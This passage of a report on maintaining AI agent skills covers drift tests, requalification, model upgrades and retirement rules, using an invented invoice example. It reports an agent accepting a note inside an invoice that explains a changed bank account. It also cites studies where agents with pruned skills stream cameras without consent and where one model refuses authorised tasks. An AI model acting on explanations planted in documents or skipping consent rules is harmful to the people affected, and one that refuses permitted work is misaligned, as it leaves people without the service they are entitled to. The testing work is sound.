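| True success rate | Chance of an alarm in one week |
|---|---|
| 70%, no drift | 5% |
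| 60%, the agent's rate without the skill | 24% |
| 40%, serious drift | 87% |

The company would have two or three false alarms a year, or about 17 if it ran the same test every day. The boundary tests need a stricter rule, since a single missed change of bank account justifies an investigation.

The test copy also has to change when the live system does. If the live system moves to version 4 of the interface while the test copy stays on version 3, the trials will pass but live tickets will fail. Updating the test copy first, as Automation Anywhere does with its sandboxes, gives a company time to find problems before they affect suppliers.

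Repeating recorded calls checks only the tools and takes fewer resources, because no agent has to solve a task. In Chen and colleagues' method, a company records a tool's responses to a set of valid calls when it admits the tool. It later repeats some of the calls and compares the responses, ignoring details that always vary, such as timestamps. A difference shows which tool changed.

In one experiment, this check reduced the number of tasks affected by altered tools from 15 of 16 to 9, but the task success rate stayed the same. The check can't detect effects that don't appear in a response, or changes that none of the recorded calls reach. Two altered tools in the study passed every time because no recorded call reached the change. On a live system, the company should repeat only calls that read data, because repeating a hold would block a real invoice.

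### Changes that each method would catch

Suppose each of the following changes happens separately at the invented company, after the skill has reached full release.

| Invented change | Contract check | Recorded calls | Trial tickets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 4 of the interface renames the supplier field | Yes, if someone supplies the release notes | Yes | Yes, if the test copy has version 4 |
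| A help page mentioned in the skill moves | No alarm, correctly | No alarm, correctly | No alarm, correctly |
| Holds expire after seven days unless the call sets an end date | No, because the skill doesn't mention expiry | Yes, in the test copy, if the response gives the end date | Only if the test looks again after a week |
| The agent's account loses access to delivery records | Only if the company adds a check of the account | Yes, if the calls use that account | Only if the test account loses access too |
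| The company changes the model | No, unless the model is listed as a contract | No | Yes, if results fall far enough |
| A new policy requires a clerk's consent before any hold on a small supplier's invoice | No | No | No, because the expected answers follow the old policy |

The policy change is the hardest to detect because all the software works as before. The agent still places holds correctly by the old rule. The trial tickets also use that rule, so the test program would fail an agent that correctly asked a clerk about a small supplier's invoice.

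Detecting this change depends on a person. The dependency graph names the payments policy and its owner, so the invented company requires the owner to look up the affected skills before issuing a new edition. A program could watch the policy file and send an alert when its text changes, but someone would still have to work out what the change means for the skill. The program would also miss a rule that the finance director announced only in a meeting.

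Routine checks on live tickets would be slow to catch mistakes caused by a missed announcement. At full release, a clerk checks five of each week's 100 tickets. If one ticket in ten concerns a small supplier, the clerk will see one about every two weeks, and the agent will have handled about 20 by then. The clerk will recognise the mistake only if someone has told them about the new policy.

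## Repairing and requalifying a skill after a change

When a skill or its surroundings change, the owner has to decide whether agents may keep using it and how much of the original testing to repeat. Repeating all of it after every small edit is unrealistic, and GSA's unfinished annual reviews show that checks don't get completed when they require too much work from staff. The table below is a synthesis that matches the work to the change. "Restricted" means a person approves each action.

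| Trigger | Status in the meantime | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| An edit to the skill | The approved version stays live; the edited one is a candidate | Tests of the changed steps, all stop tests and all past incidents; for a new description, also the tests of when agents load the skill |
| A changed dependency | Live while the old version of the dependency still runs; otherwise restricted, or suspended if mistakes would be hard to undo | Tests that use the dependency, for this skill and any that rely on it |
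| A new model or harness | Live on the old one only | Everything, including the comparison with and without the skill |
| A changed policy | Suspended for the affected cases from the day the policy applies | New expected answers first, then every test they alter |
| Wider permissions | Live with the old permissions | The risk review, tests of the new actions and the staged release |
| An incident | Suspended if serious, otherwise restricted | The incident as a new test, then all the others |
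| Long disuse | Restricted for the first few uses | Dependency checks, ordinary tasks and stop tests |

Long disuse is on the list because a skill unused for six months has no recent results to show whether it still works. Small edits can also add up, and European rules for medicine makers contain a similar warning about changes to equipment. An owner should therefore run the full set of tests after every few edits, even if each one was minor.

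*SkillZip Pro* (2026) describes a tool for shortening skills that can also help identify what to recheck after a patch. The tool lists the changed files, the files that refer to them and the files they refer to. It rereads only the changed text and reuses its earlier results for the rest. An owner could use a list like this to choose a minimum set of tests. Other tests may be needed because a model reads a skill's instructions together, so a change to one step can affect how it carries out another.

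### How well agents carry a software release into a skill

An agent can draft the repair itself. *Repo2Skill-Evo*, published in August 2026 by researchers at ByteDance, Peking University and Beijing Jiaotong University, is a benchmark that measures how well agents do this. Each skill explains how to work with one code repository. The researchers gave an agent a set of skills for one release of the software and the official list of code changes in the next release. The agent had 50 turns to correct the outdated guidance without changing the rest. The benchmark covers 105 such updates to 57 repositories, and the median update made 92 lines of the skills wrong.

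For example, version 2.3.0 of Flask, a toolkit for building websites, removed the FLASK_ENV setting and the features that went with it. One skill mentioned them in a reference table, its instructions and a script. All three were now wrong, but agents could still find and load the skill, and no error message showed that it was out of date.

The researchers marked every stale line in advance. Recall is the share of stale lines that the agent deleted or changed. Precision is the share of its deletions and changes that affected stale lines. The main score, F1, combines them:

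F1 = 2 × stale lines changed ÷ (all stale lines + all old lines changed)

If a release makes 92 lines stale and an agent changes 100 old lines, 69 of them stale, the agent's recall is 75 per cent (69 of 92), its precision is 69 per cent (69 of 100) and its F1 is 72 per cent.

| Model | F1 | Precision | Affected files it found | Old lines changed per stale line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.7% | 75.7% | 95% | 1.01 |
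| GLM-5.1 | 64.3% | 72.4% | 95% | 1.01 |
| GPT-5.4 | 58.8% | 55.7% | 93% | 2.84 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 47.0% | 71.6% | 74% | 0.60 |
| Doubao Seed2 Pro | 39.8% | 73.3% | 53% | 0.42 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 29.9% | 74.9% | 51% | 0.30 |

The weaker models mostly missed necessary changes. MiniMax M2.5 found about half the affected files and corrected 22.6 per cent of the stale lines. GPT-5.4 corrected the most stale lines, 74.6 per cent, but it edited too much, changing nearly three old lines for each stale one. In a business skill, an unnecessary edit could remove a stop condition.

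On the 20 hardest updates, giving agents a list of the affected files raised the average F1 from 32.8 to 45.0 per cent, but the best model still reached only 62.3 per cent. A dependency graph would therefore save an agent some searching but would not make its repair trustworthy.

The benchmark includes only releases that had made something stale, so the results don't show how often that happens. F1 gives credit for changing a stale line even if the new text is wrong, and nobody ran the updated skills on real tasks. Newer models may do better than the six tested. Despite these limits, a person should search the whole folder for every old name and read each deleted line before approving an agent's repair.

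### Checks before and after each step

El Hattami, Chapados and Pal (2026), in *SKILL.nb*, try to make procedures survive changes that nobody has repaired yet. *SKILL.nb*, presented at ICML 2026, a leading machine-learning conference, covers work on websites, where buttons move without notice. The system stores each procedure as a versioned notebook, a document that combines text, runnable code and the recorded results of running it. A run goes as follows:

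1. Before a step, a short program checks that the web page is in the expected state. If it isn't, the agent tries to fix the problem on the spot.
2. The agent runs the step's stored code, if there is any.
3. A second check confirms the result. If it fails, the agent follows the step's written procedure, and if that fails too, it works from the step's stated purpose alone.
4. If at least a quarter of the steps have run into trouble, the agent plans the remaining ones afresh. If it can't finish, the run counts as a failure.

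A fix made during a run doesn't change the stored notebook until maintenance agents have tested it, for example against recorded runs that used to pass. If a step's code needs repair too often, the step goes back to written instructions.

Falling back from stored code to the written procedure is risky when a step changes something. If the code has already released a payment and only the second check failed, an agent that then follows the written procedure could pay the supplier twice. The agent should first check whether the earlier attempt took effect.

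El Hattami and colleagues compared SKILL.nb with ReasoningBank, which stores lessons, and Agent Workflow Memory, which stores workflows. Unlike SKILL.nb, both keep what they learn only as text for the agent to read. Each system first attempted 812 web tasks, then made three more attempts at each task it had solved, with different starting pages and reworded requests.

| Measure | SKILL.nb | ReasoningBank | Agent Workflow Memory |
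|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved in the first round | 53.7% | 49.8% | 46.4% |
| Of those, solved again in all three repeats | 91.7% | 76.2% | 71.6% |
| Later failures recovered within two repair attempts | 72.9% | 63.0% | 58.0% |
| Earlier successes that a repair broke | 4.2% | 15.0% | 17.0% |

The last row is the most convincing because the 95 per cent confidence intervals for SKILL.nb (2.4 to 7.4 per cent) and ReasoningBank (10.9 to 20.3 per cent) don't overlap, whereas the intervals for recovery do. Each system repaired its own failures and rechecked its own successes, so the comparison isn't exactly like for like. The step checks seem to matter, since removing them raised the share of broken successes from 3.3 to 18.6 per cent on a harder set of 258 tasks.

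The researchers also tested a real software upgrade. They let each system learn 180 tasks on version 15.7 of GitLab, a site for managing code, and then moved the same data to versions 16.11 and 18.9. In the old version, an agent opened a project's history by clicking a link that showed the number of commits. The newer versions have a "History" button instead, and its location differs between the two.

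| Tasks solved on GitLab 18.9 | SKILL.nb | ReasoningBank | Agent Workflow Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting with nothing stored | 110 | 90 | 88 |
| Using what it learned on 15.7 | 111 | 70 | 62 |

On version 16.11, SKILL.nb solved 111 tasks from a fresh start and 108 with its old notebooks. The notebooks therefore did little or no harm after the upgrade, whereas the other systems solved at least 20 fewer tasks on 18.9 with their old memories than without them. The notebooks also gave almost no advantage over learning afresh. All these tests used the same language model, so they don't show whether the notebooks would still work with a different one.

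### Patching and rewriting

*How Agent Skills Evolve* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) examined 84,200 skills on GitHub and 750,898 related commits. Most changes added to the existing text or refined it, and reorganisation was rare.

Automatic systems often also limit how much a repair can change. *SkillProx* (2026) instructs the agent not to rewrite a whole skill. In *ESCROW* (2026), which deals with business workflows, the agent must keep the headings, their order and the existing tool calls unless the agreed plan says otherwise. *Program-Aided Patchable Skill Evolution* (2026) has the agent propose edits line by line after reviewing earlier patches, including rejected ones. A short patch is easier to review and leaves less untested text.

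Rewording a skill can affect results even when its meaning stays the same. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Together, Failing Apart*, studied models trained alongside their own skill libraries. In one setting, such rewording lowered a success rate of 50.3 per cent by 10.9 points. Most companies use a general model that has never trained on their skills, so they will probably see smaller losses, but the result is still a reason to test rewrites that look cosmetic.

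Patches also pile up, as in the spreadsheet skill that grew to 50 rules. To limit this, *Skill Transfer* (Lan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) requires that if a patch doesn't reduce the number of failures, the next one must replace the instruction instead of adding to it. If failures increase, the agent first undoes or narrows the harmful edit. When a skill has become too cluttered to patch, the owner should have it rewritten and treat the result as a new candidate with no record of success.

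### Tests from past successes and past incidents

A regression test checks that a change hasn't broken something that used to work. *SkillCommit* (2026) describes a system that replays a changed skill on the earlier cases it came from. In one example with seven groups of skills, the system accepted 17 new versions and held back 17 other candidates, keeping them from replacing skills that worked.

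An average score can hide this kind of damage. *The Regression Tax* (Tank and Nama, 2026) compared three agents with and without skills on 486 office tasks, using three skill libraries for each agent. With skills, 553 failures became successes and 324 successes became failures. Each task ran only once per condition, so some results changed by chance. In one comparison, the library that fixed the fewest tasks had the largest net gain, because it fixed ten and broke two, while another fixed 12 and broke seven. A requalification report should therefore list newly broken tasks separately.

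Some of those tasks failed even though the agent never opened a skill. Tank and Nama attribute 14 of the 81 new failures on financial questions to skill descriptions, which are always in the agent's context. After changing a description, an owner should also test a few tasks unrelated to the skill.

A past success can be a misleading test, because an agent that solved a ticket once may fail it the next time by chance. The owner should run the old and new versions on the same tickets, or keep only tickets that the old version solves every time.

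Past incidents are rare and especially valuable as test cases, so the owner should add each one to the test set permanently, with the correct behaviour written down. The owner should also confirm that the faulty version fails the test. Otherwise the test may not reproduce the problem. A repair can easily fail to fix the intended problem. In the GitHub study, Huang and colleagues compared security scans from before and after changes meant to improve security, and only a small fraction of the changes reduced the reported risks.

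The old version should remain available until the new one has been shown to work in actual use. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) call rollback the rarest capability in the lifecycle they describe in *Always-On Agents*, a survey of agents with lasting memory.

### A new model reads the same skill differently

A model carries out a written skill much as an interpreter runs a program, and even a better model can get things wrong that the old one got right. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) tested models that judge whether a document answers a search query. With one prompt, moving from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 lost 6.7 per cent of the older model's correct judgements. Going back to Llama 3 lost 21.8 per cent of the newer model's correct judgements, so returning to an old model can also introduce errors.

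It is also hard to predict which tasks a model will do worse on after an update. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) tested sending the riskiest tenth of requests back to the old model. The best warning sign differed between updates, and only one of the three examples the paper discusses showed a clear overall gain, of 1.8 points. A company therefore can't safely limit its tests to the cases that look risky.

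Results on moving skills between models vary widely. In *CoEvoSkills* (2026), skills developed by Claude Opus 4.6 raised the pass rates of six other models by about 35 to 44 points. *SkillGen* (2026) reports results for 120 pairings of a skill from one model with an agent running on another. The skill raised the score by more than five points in 42 per cent of pairings and lowered it in 30 per cent.

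Lan and colleagues found more harm when they gave weaker models skills that worked well for a strong one. In six of eight tests, the weaker model did worse with the skill than with none. GPT-5.4 mini, for example, solved 48.0 per cent of spreadsheet tasks without a skill and 39.5 per cent with one. The strong model had been inspecting files and verifying results without being told to, but the weaker models skipped those steps. When the researchers added the steps to the skill, GPT-5.4 mini reached 51.5 per cent, and the strong model improved from 67.5 to as much as 81.3 per cent. A company that develops skills on an expensive model and then switches to a cheaper one may run into the same problem.

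Revising a skill for a new model is often worth the effort. *SkillRevise* (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.7 on 57 tasks that GPT-5.5 had solved. Opus solved 16 without a skill, 33 with GPT-5.5's skills and 41 with skills revised for Opus. *WikiSkill* (2026) suggests that general procedures transfer well, while workarounds for one model's weaknesses can make another perform worse. A skill's record should therefore identify which instructions are workarounds, and for which model.

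In *Managing Procedural Memory in LLM Agents*, Belikova, Parchiev and colleagues (2026) found that skills drawn from several models' traces transferred best. They reached 73.1 per cent accuracy across models, compared with 36.0 to 59.4 per cent for skills drawn from one model's traces.

The same paper shows that skills don't always transfer between jobs. A skill for handling PDF files gained 11.7 points when the researchers developed and tested it on project managers' tasks, and 6.2 points when they used data scientists' tasks. When they tested each version on the other group's tasks, scores fell by 4.8 to 7.5 points, probably because one group summarises documents and the other extracts data. Before offering a skill to another department, its owner should test it on that department's work.

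### The invoice skill after two upgrades

In the invented example, the supplier of the accounting software announces that version 4 of its invoice interface will replace version 3 in eight weeks. The new version renames the supplier field and makes holds expire after seven days unless a request specifies otherwise. Version 0.3 of the skill stays live on the old interface while the company prepares. The dependency graph also identifies the credit-note and weekly report skills, whose owners run their own checks.

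An agent drafts version 0.4 from the release notes. It corrects the field name, makes each hold last until a clerk lifts it, and adds a check of the end date. It also shortens the stop conditions and drops the words "including the bank account". The reviewer notices the deletion and restores the missing words.

The company sets these tests and pass marks for the interface upgrade and for a model upgrade a few months later. All the figures are invented.

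| Test | Interface upgrade | Model upgrade | Pass mark | If it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded calls that read data | All | None | The release notes explain every difference | Ask the supplier |
| Hold still in place after eight days on the test system's clock | 20 tickets | 5 tickets | All | Repair the step |
| Credit notes and rent invoices | None, because the description is the same | 20 runs | The agent never uses the skill | Revise the description |
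| Changed bank account | 10 runs | 50 runs | The agent stops every time | Reject the version |
| Other stop tests | 10 runs each | 10 runs each | At least 9 of 10 | Repair the step |
| Past incidents | 3 runs each | 3 runs each | None recurs | Reject the version |
| Ordinary tickets | 20 | 20 | At least 11 correct | Read the failed traces |
| Shadow run on live tickets | None | 200 | At most 7 wrong invoices; the interval for the change in success stays above −5 points | Keep the old model |

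The company already uses the mark of 11 out of 20 for its weekly trials. The limit of seven wrong invoices is a compromise. If the true error rate is still 2 per cent, the skill will exceed the limit about 5 per cent of the time. If the rate has risen to 5 per cent, the skill will still pass about one time in five.

Version 0.4 passes, with 15 of the 20 ordinary tickets correct. A clerk approves its first ten live holds because the agent now places them differently. On the day of the switch, clerks also check every open hold from the old interface, in case the new rule makes it expire.

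For the model upgrade, the company keeps version 0.4 live on the old model, which its supplier will offer for another three months. If the tests are not complete by then, a clerk will have to approve every hold.

The new model fails one of the 50 bank-account tests. The invoice in that test carries a note saying that the supplier has changed banks, and the agent accepts the note as an explanation. The company writes version 0.5, which tells the agent to ask a clerk even if a document explains the change. The company then adds the failed case to the permanent tests and starts again with 50 new tickets. This time the agent stops on all 50, but its true miss rate could still be as high as about 6 per cent.

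In the shadow run, the old model with version 0.4 gets 142 of 200 tickets right, and the new model with version 0.5 gets 158. The new combination corrects 30 of the old one's errors but fails on 14 tickets the old one got right, a net gain of eight percentage points with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 2 to 14. It chooses the wrong invoice three times. The accounts-payable manager approves version 0.5 for the new model only, and the release begins at the sampled stage.

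The company also runs the new model without any skill, and the model gets 155 of the 200 tickets right. The skill now adds 1.5 percentage points, down from ten on the old model. The manager keeps the skill for now because, without it, the new model missed the changed bank account in six of the 50 tests.

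## Retiring a skill

The hypothetical invoice skill now raises the agent's success rate by only 1.5 percentage points. Whether its owner should keep it depends on why the gain is so small. Owners also retire skills for other reasons, and each reason calls for a different action.

| Reason | Typical evidence | What the owner should do |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Agents do worse with the skill, or it causes a serious incident | Suspend it at once. Retire it for every model unless a repaired version passes requalification |
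| Superseded | A newer skill or version does the same job | Keep it for rollback until the replacement has worked in live use, then retire it |
| Internalized | One model does the work reliably without it | Retire it for that model only |
| Unused | No agent has loaded it for a long time | Find out whether any suitable task came up before deciding |
| Without an owner | The owner has left or changed jobs | Restrict it and set a date for finding a new owner. Retire it if nobody accepts |

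### When a skill makes no difference

A gain near zero has two possible explanations. The model may already do the work well without the skill, in which case the skill is internalized. Or the model may fail even with the skill, a state that *Beyond Gain* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) calls "uncovered".

Wang and colleagues compare two rules for retiring a skill, both based on agent scores between 0 and 1. The gain rule, which comes from earlier work on library maintenance, retires a skill if the agent's scores with and without it differ by less than 0.10. Their own rule uses only the score without the skill and retires the skill if that score is at least 0.8.

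| With the skill (A) | Without it (U) | Gain | Explanation | Gain rule | Unaided-score rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.03 | The model no longer needs the skill | Retire | Retire |
| 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.70 | The skill works | Keep | Keep |
| 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 | The model fails either way | Retire | Keep |

In the last row, the gain rule misclassifies a failing skill as one the model has outgrown. The owner would then believe the model can do the work, and nobody would repair the skill. This happens with real skills too. In a 49-skill version of SWE-Skills-Bench that Wang and colleagues cite, 39 skills produced no gain, but for 15 of those, the agent failed some tasks both with and without the skill.

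Running the same test more often doesn't solve the problem, because when a model fails with or without the skill, the true gain is close to zero and more runs only measure it more precisely. Suppose an agent's true chance of passing a task is 0.10 with the skill and 0.05 without it. The gain rule would retire the skill about 66 per cent of the time with three runs in each arm, about 89 per cent with 100 runs, and almost 100 per cent with 1,000. More runs help the unaided-score rule, because the measured score settles near 0.05, far below 0.8. Wang and colleagues prove that any measure that equals zero whenever the two scores are equal has the same weakness as the gain rule, so using a ratio instead of a difference wouldn't help.

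Testing on different tasks is more useful than repeating one task. Wang and colleagues estimate that the unaided-score rule is wrong for 16.1 per cent of skills after three runs of a single task and 15.2 per cent after nine. It is wrong for 11.4 per cent after one run on each of three different tasks. Extra tasks are worth running mainly when the unaided score is close to 0.8.

### How reliable the unaided score is

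Wang and colleagues tested 1,251 public skills on four models. For each skill, a language model wrote a task that stated the goal but left out the knowledge the skill provides. A judging model then marked every attempt against a hidden list of criteria. Only criteria that depend on the skill's content counted, so an agent got no credit for just producing a file.

A high unaided score may just mean that the task was too easy. The researchers therefore trust a high score only if the skill raises another model's score on the same criteria by more than 0.1, a check they call the validity gate. The gate rejected 47 per cent of the tasks on which the main model scored 0.8 or more and so appeared to have internalized the skill. A weaker model is useful for this check because it is more likely to need the help.

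| | Gain rule | Unaided-score rule |
|---|---|---|
| Internalized skills retired | 61.3% | 77.1% |
| Uncovered skills retired, judged on the same task | 57.5% | 0% |
| Uncovered skills retired, judged on a different task | 45% | 14% |
| Agreement between verdicts from two tasks (0 is chance, 1 is perfect) | 0.23 | 0.42 |

The zero is true by definition, because Wang and colleagues count a skill as uncovered only if the unaided score is below 0.4. The next row is fairer because one task determined whether the skill was uncovered and another determined the verdict. However, that row includes only 29 decisions, and the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference runs from 7 to 52 points. An agreement of 0.42 is also modest, so one test task is a weak basis for retiring a skill.

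The judge also made mistakes. A stronger model re-marked 99 results near the threshold and found no support for 9 per cent of the judge's full marks that it could check. Wang and colleagues calculate that such errors raise unaided scores near the threshold by about 0.1, which is a reason to set the threshold high.

They also deleted skills from SkillsBench and reran its tasks. The unaided-score rule chose 18 skills to delete and a version of the gain rule chose 31, with ten in common. Neither deletion detectably changed the average result, although deleting every skill lowered it by 19.1 points. The experiment therefore shows that the rules choose different skills, but not that deleting the gain rule's choices lowers the average result more.

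It did expose a problem with all-or-nothing marking. The gain rule counted an attempt as a pass only if it met every criterion, and no attempt did so for 28 of its 31 skills. Agents therefore scored zero both with and without those skills, although they met more than half of the skill-related criteria without them and a larger share with them.

The unaided-score rule can retire a skill that still helps. If an agent succeeds on 82 per cent of tasks without a skill and 97 per cent with it, the rule retires the skill and the failure rate rises from 3 to 18 per cent. Of the 209 internalized skills that the rule retired, 39 were still raising the score by at least 0.1. For business use, a combined rule looks better. It retires a skill only if the gain is below 0.10 and the score with the skill is at least 0.7. When judged on a different task, this rule retired 7 per cent of uncovered skills. A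 company could require a score above 0.7 for important work.

Each verdict applies to one model. Across the four models, 37 per cent of skills received contradictory verdicts. The verdicts for any two models differed on 14 to 23 per cent of skills, while repeating the runs on the same model changed the verdict on only 5 to 9 per cent. Of the skills that either rule retired for one model, 19 to 32 per cent were working for another. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend retiring a skill reversibly, by hiding it from one model and leaving it in the library for the rest. Checking a new model takes 61 per cent less work than starting afresh, since a company can reuse the tasks and the evidence from other models.

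### Rules that ordinary tasks never test

An average score can hide the loss of an essential rule. A model that meets nine of ten criteria but doesn't ask for consent scores 0.9, so the skill looks internalized.

Zhan, Ma and Haddadi (2026), in *Safe Skill Retirement for Physical Agents*, studied skill retirement using 12 skills for devices such as door locks, heaters and cameras. One skill, for streaming from a living-room camera, requires current consent from everyone in the household. For each of four models, a program pruned every skill by trying to delete each instruction and keeping the deletion if the agent could still complete authorised tasks. It removed at least 94 per cent of the instructions for each model. The agent could still complete the authorised tasks with all 48 pruned versions, including 31 that had no instructions left.

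The researchers then repeated the requests with one fact changed. For example, the agent received the same request for the same camera, but one resident had not consented. The table counts the forbidden actions that took place in 108 such tests of each model.

| Model | Full skill | Pruned skill | Pruned skill with the rules restored as text | Pruned skill with a software check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
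| GPT-5.6-sol | 0 | 43 | 0 | 0 |
| Grok-4.6 | 0 | 58 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemma4:31b | 36 | 108 | 28 | 0 |
| Qwen3.8:27b | 2 | 56 | 1 | 0 |

Pruning raised the total from 38 to 265 in 432 tests. This increase could not have shown up in the authorised tasks, because everyone had consented in all of them, so an agent that ignored consent would behave the same as one that checked for it.

Written rules were enough to prevent forbidden actions in two of the four models. With the software check, which examined each action just before it reached the device, none of the four carried out a forbidden action. But GPT-5.6-sol then completed only 27 of 36 authorised tasks, compared with 34 with the full skill. The check blocked none of the nine failed tasks, because the model refused to act before the check ran.

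Zhan and colleagues propose two conditions for pruning or retiring a skill. Success on authorised tasks may fall by no more than ten percentage points, and no forbidden action may occur. The conditions are separate so that good results on authorised tasks can't compensate for a forbidden action. A software check combined with a short statement of the agent's responsibilities met both conditions for all four models, though one more refusal by GPT-5.6-sol would have meant failure.

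Nearly all these tests used simulated devices, and people sorted the instructions into working advice and permission rules by hand. In a small trial with a real camera, two models given pruned skills opened the stream without authority, and the software check prevented it. Even no failures in 108 tests would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 3 per cent, but the basic argument doesn't depend on the size of the experiment. Before retiring a skill, its owner should list every permission, consent and stop rule in it and test each one with a pair of cases that differ only in that respect.

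### Skills that nobody has used lately

Disuse is easy to measure, and some systems act on it automatically. Hermes Agent, an open-source agent from Nous Research, writes its own skills and has a maintenance program, the curator, that archives unused ones. In CodeCut's *Hermes Agent Can Write Its Own Skills*, a hands-on test, the curator was set to mark a skill as stale after 30 days without use and archive it after 90. Nous Research's document *Curator* now lists defaults of 14 and 30 days, although some passages still give the older figures.

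These limits suit a personal assistant that collects dozens of narrow skills. They are dangerous for essential but rarely needed procedures, such as closing the accounts at year end or responding to suspected fraud. The table shows the chance that the curator would archive a skill before its next use, assuming the need arises at random.

| Average need | Archived after 90 days | Archived after 30 days |
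|---|---|---|
| Once a week | Almost 0% | 1% |
| Once a month | 5% | 37% |
| Once a quarter | 37% | 72% |
| Once a year | 78% | 92% |

A year-end procedure that agents use only in January would go into the archive every spring. The next January, the agent would probably improvise, perhaps without anyone realising that a tested procedure existed.

Hermes has some protection against this. A user can pin a skill to keep it out of the archive, and the curator skips any skill named in a scheduled job, even a paused one. The curator never deletes an archived skill by itself, and a user can restore one with a single command. But a fraud procedure has no schedule, so it is protected from archiving only if someone knows in advance that it is critical and remembers to pin it.

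*Self-Evolving Neuro-Symbolic Skills for Tool-Augmented Spatial Reasoning* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) counts idle time in tasks instead of days. The basic limit is 100 tasks, extended to about 150 for older entries. This avoids retiring skills just because the agent had few tasks that month, but it still ignores how serious it would be to lose the skill.

The owner can better judge an idle skill by counting the suitable tasks that arrived while it was unused. If there were none, disuse is no evidence against the skill, and the owner should keep it and set a date for its next trial run. If 40 arrived and agents never opened the skill, its description may be poor, or the model may now be able to do the tasks without it. The owner can find out by testing the agent with and without the skill.

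Disuse rules can also archive skills that have just been given a new owner. The curator manages only skills with a particular marker, and an example in its documentation shows 43 managed skills and 112 unmanaged ones. A user can put the unmanaged skills under its management, but they keep their accumulated idle time, so the next run may archive them. A company that assigns new owners to neglected skills should let those owners review them before any automatic rule applies.

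### Whether a retired skill may return

A harmful skill should stay out, but an internalized one may become useful again. *SELM* and a system named TrackRL handle this differently.

In *SELM*, Hu and colleagues move poorly performing skills to a "graveyard" and block new skills from using their names. Without the graveyard, the agent's score on the spreadsheet benchmark fell from 56.5 to 50.4 per cent, which suggests that systems tend to recreate failed skills. But the result comes from one benchmark and one model. A bad skill could also return under a new name, and the graveyard holds at most 50 entries.

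*Trackable Skill Library Lifecycle Management for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* describes TrackRL, which trains a model and its skill library together. TrackRL removes a skill as harmful only when even the optimistic end of its estimated benefit is below zero. It then permanently rejects any new skill that closely resembles the removed one. It retires a skill as internalized only when the skill has no estimated benefit and the model has a high success rate without it. That rate must also exceed the model's usual unaided success rate on the same type of task, so that an easy type of task doesn't make every skill look internalized. If the model later forgets how to do the work, its failures can lead the system to write the skill again as a new candidate.

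Blocking similar text has a serious drawback, since a corrected skill usually resembles the faulty one. Version 0.2 of the invented invoice skill corrected version 0.1 by having agents hold the unapproved copy instead of the later one, and a similarity filter could easily have rejected it. A company should block the exact files of a harmful skill by their checksum and keep the test that exposed the fault. Any similar candidate would have to pass that test and get a person's approval.

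A skill retired because the model has internalized it should be easier to restore than other retired skills. Most companies don't train their models, but they do replace them, and a new model may be worse at something the old one did well. The owner should therefore keep the skill and its tests, and run those tests on each new model without the skill before switching to it.

### What an old copy can do

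Marking a skill as retired in a register does not remove every copy of it. In 2012, forgotten code caused serious damage at the trading firm Knight Capital. The firm's router filled customers' orders by sending smaller orders to the market. According to Feldman's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*, a summary of the regulator's case, a technician failed to copy new code to one of the router's servers, and nobody checked. The old code on that server had once stopped sending orders when the customer's order was filled, but Knight had since moved that feature and never retested the code.

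On 1 August 2012, incoming orders triggered the old code. The router sent four million orders in 45 minutes while processing 212 customer orders, according to City A.M.'s *Knight Capital fined $12m over trading mistake* (2013). Knight lost more than $460 million and came close to bankruptcy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013).

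Knight had a chance to prevent it. Before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 automatic emails identifying an error in the router, but Finance Magnates reports that Knight did not act on them. Knight had not designed the emails as alerts. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which announced a $12 million settlement, also found that Knight had not adequately reviewed whether its controls worked (SEC, 2013).

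A forgotten skill could cause trouble in a similar way. An agent on one machine might still have a copy that nobody has tested since the surrounding software changed. The company should therefore check each machine for old copies, and any attempt to load a retired skill should alert a named person.

### Decommissioning checklist

| Item | What to do | Evidence for an auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Dependents | Find every skill that relies on this one, and repair or retire it first | Test results for each dependent skill |
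| Credentials | Remove any access that only this skill needed, on the day it retires | Access lists from before and after |
| Schedules | Change or cancel every job that names the skill, including paused jobs | A search of all scheduled jobs |
| Copies | Search shared folders, agents' machines and test systems, and close open sessions | A failed attempt to load the skill on each machine |
| Archive | Store the files, checksum, tests and reason for retirement where agents can't read them | A successful trial restore |
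| Source evidence | If someone has deleted a source trace, record which claims it supported and look for the same data in the archive | The deletion date and the claims affected |

The order of these steps matters. If the company removes access while another skill still depends on it, that skill will fail. But if the company puts off revoking credentials, it may never revoke them, as happened with the credentials of almost all the staff assigned to GSA's retired robots.

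If an archived skill's source traces have been deleted, a reviewer can't check its original claims, so the skill should return only as a new candidate with fresh tests. Deletion can also be incomplete. Hermes lets users purge archived skills, but according to Nous Research, it first saves their contents in a separate store so users can recover them. A company that has to erase personal data would need to clear that store and its backups too.

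The change log needs protection as well. Hermes records who archived, restored or deleted each skill, but if it can't write the entry, it makes the change anyway. It can also drop the oldest entries when the log reaches its size limit. A company that relies on such a log should regularly copy it to a place where agents can't change it.

### Retiring the invoice skill

At the last model upgrade, the gain rule would have retired the invented skill, but the unaided-score rule would have kept it because the agent's unaided score was 0.775, just under 0.8. Keeping it was the right choice, since the unaided model had also missed some changed bank accounts.

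A year later, the invented company tests another new model on 200 tickets. The agent resolves 176 with version 0.5 of the skill and 174 without it. The unaided score is 0.87, and the lower bound of its 95 per cent confidence interval is 0.82. To check that the tickets aren't simply easy, the company gives them to a cheaper model that it uses for other work. That model resolves 132 with the skill and 104 without it, so the tickets do test what the skill teaches.

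The company then tests the stop rules with pairs of cases. Both cases in a pair use the same two invoices, but the bank accounts match in one and differ in the other. Without the skill, the agent misses three of 50 changed accounts. Because of those misses, the accounts-payable manager refuses to retire the skill, although the agent hardly needs it for ordinary tickets.

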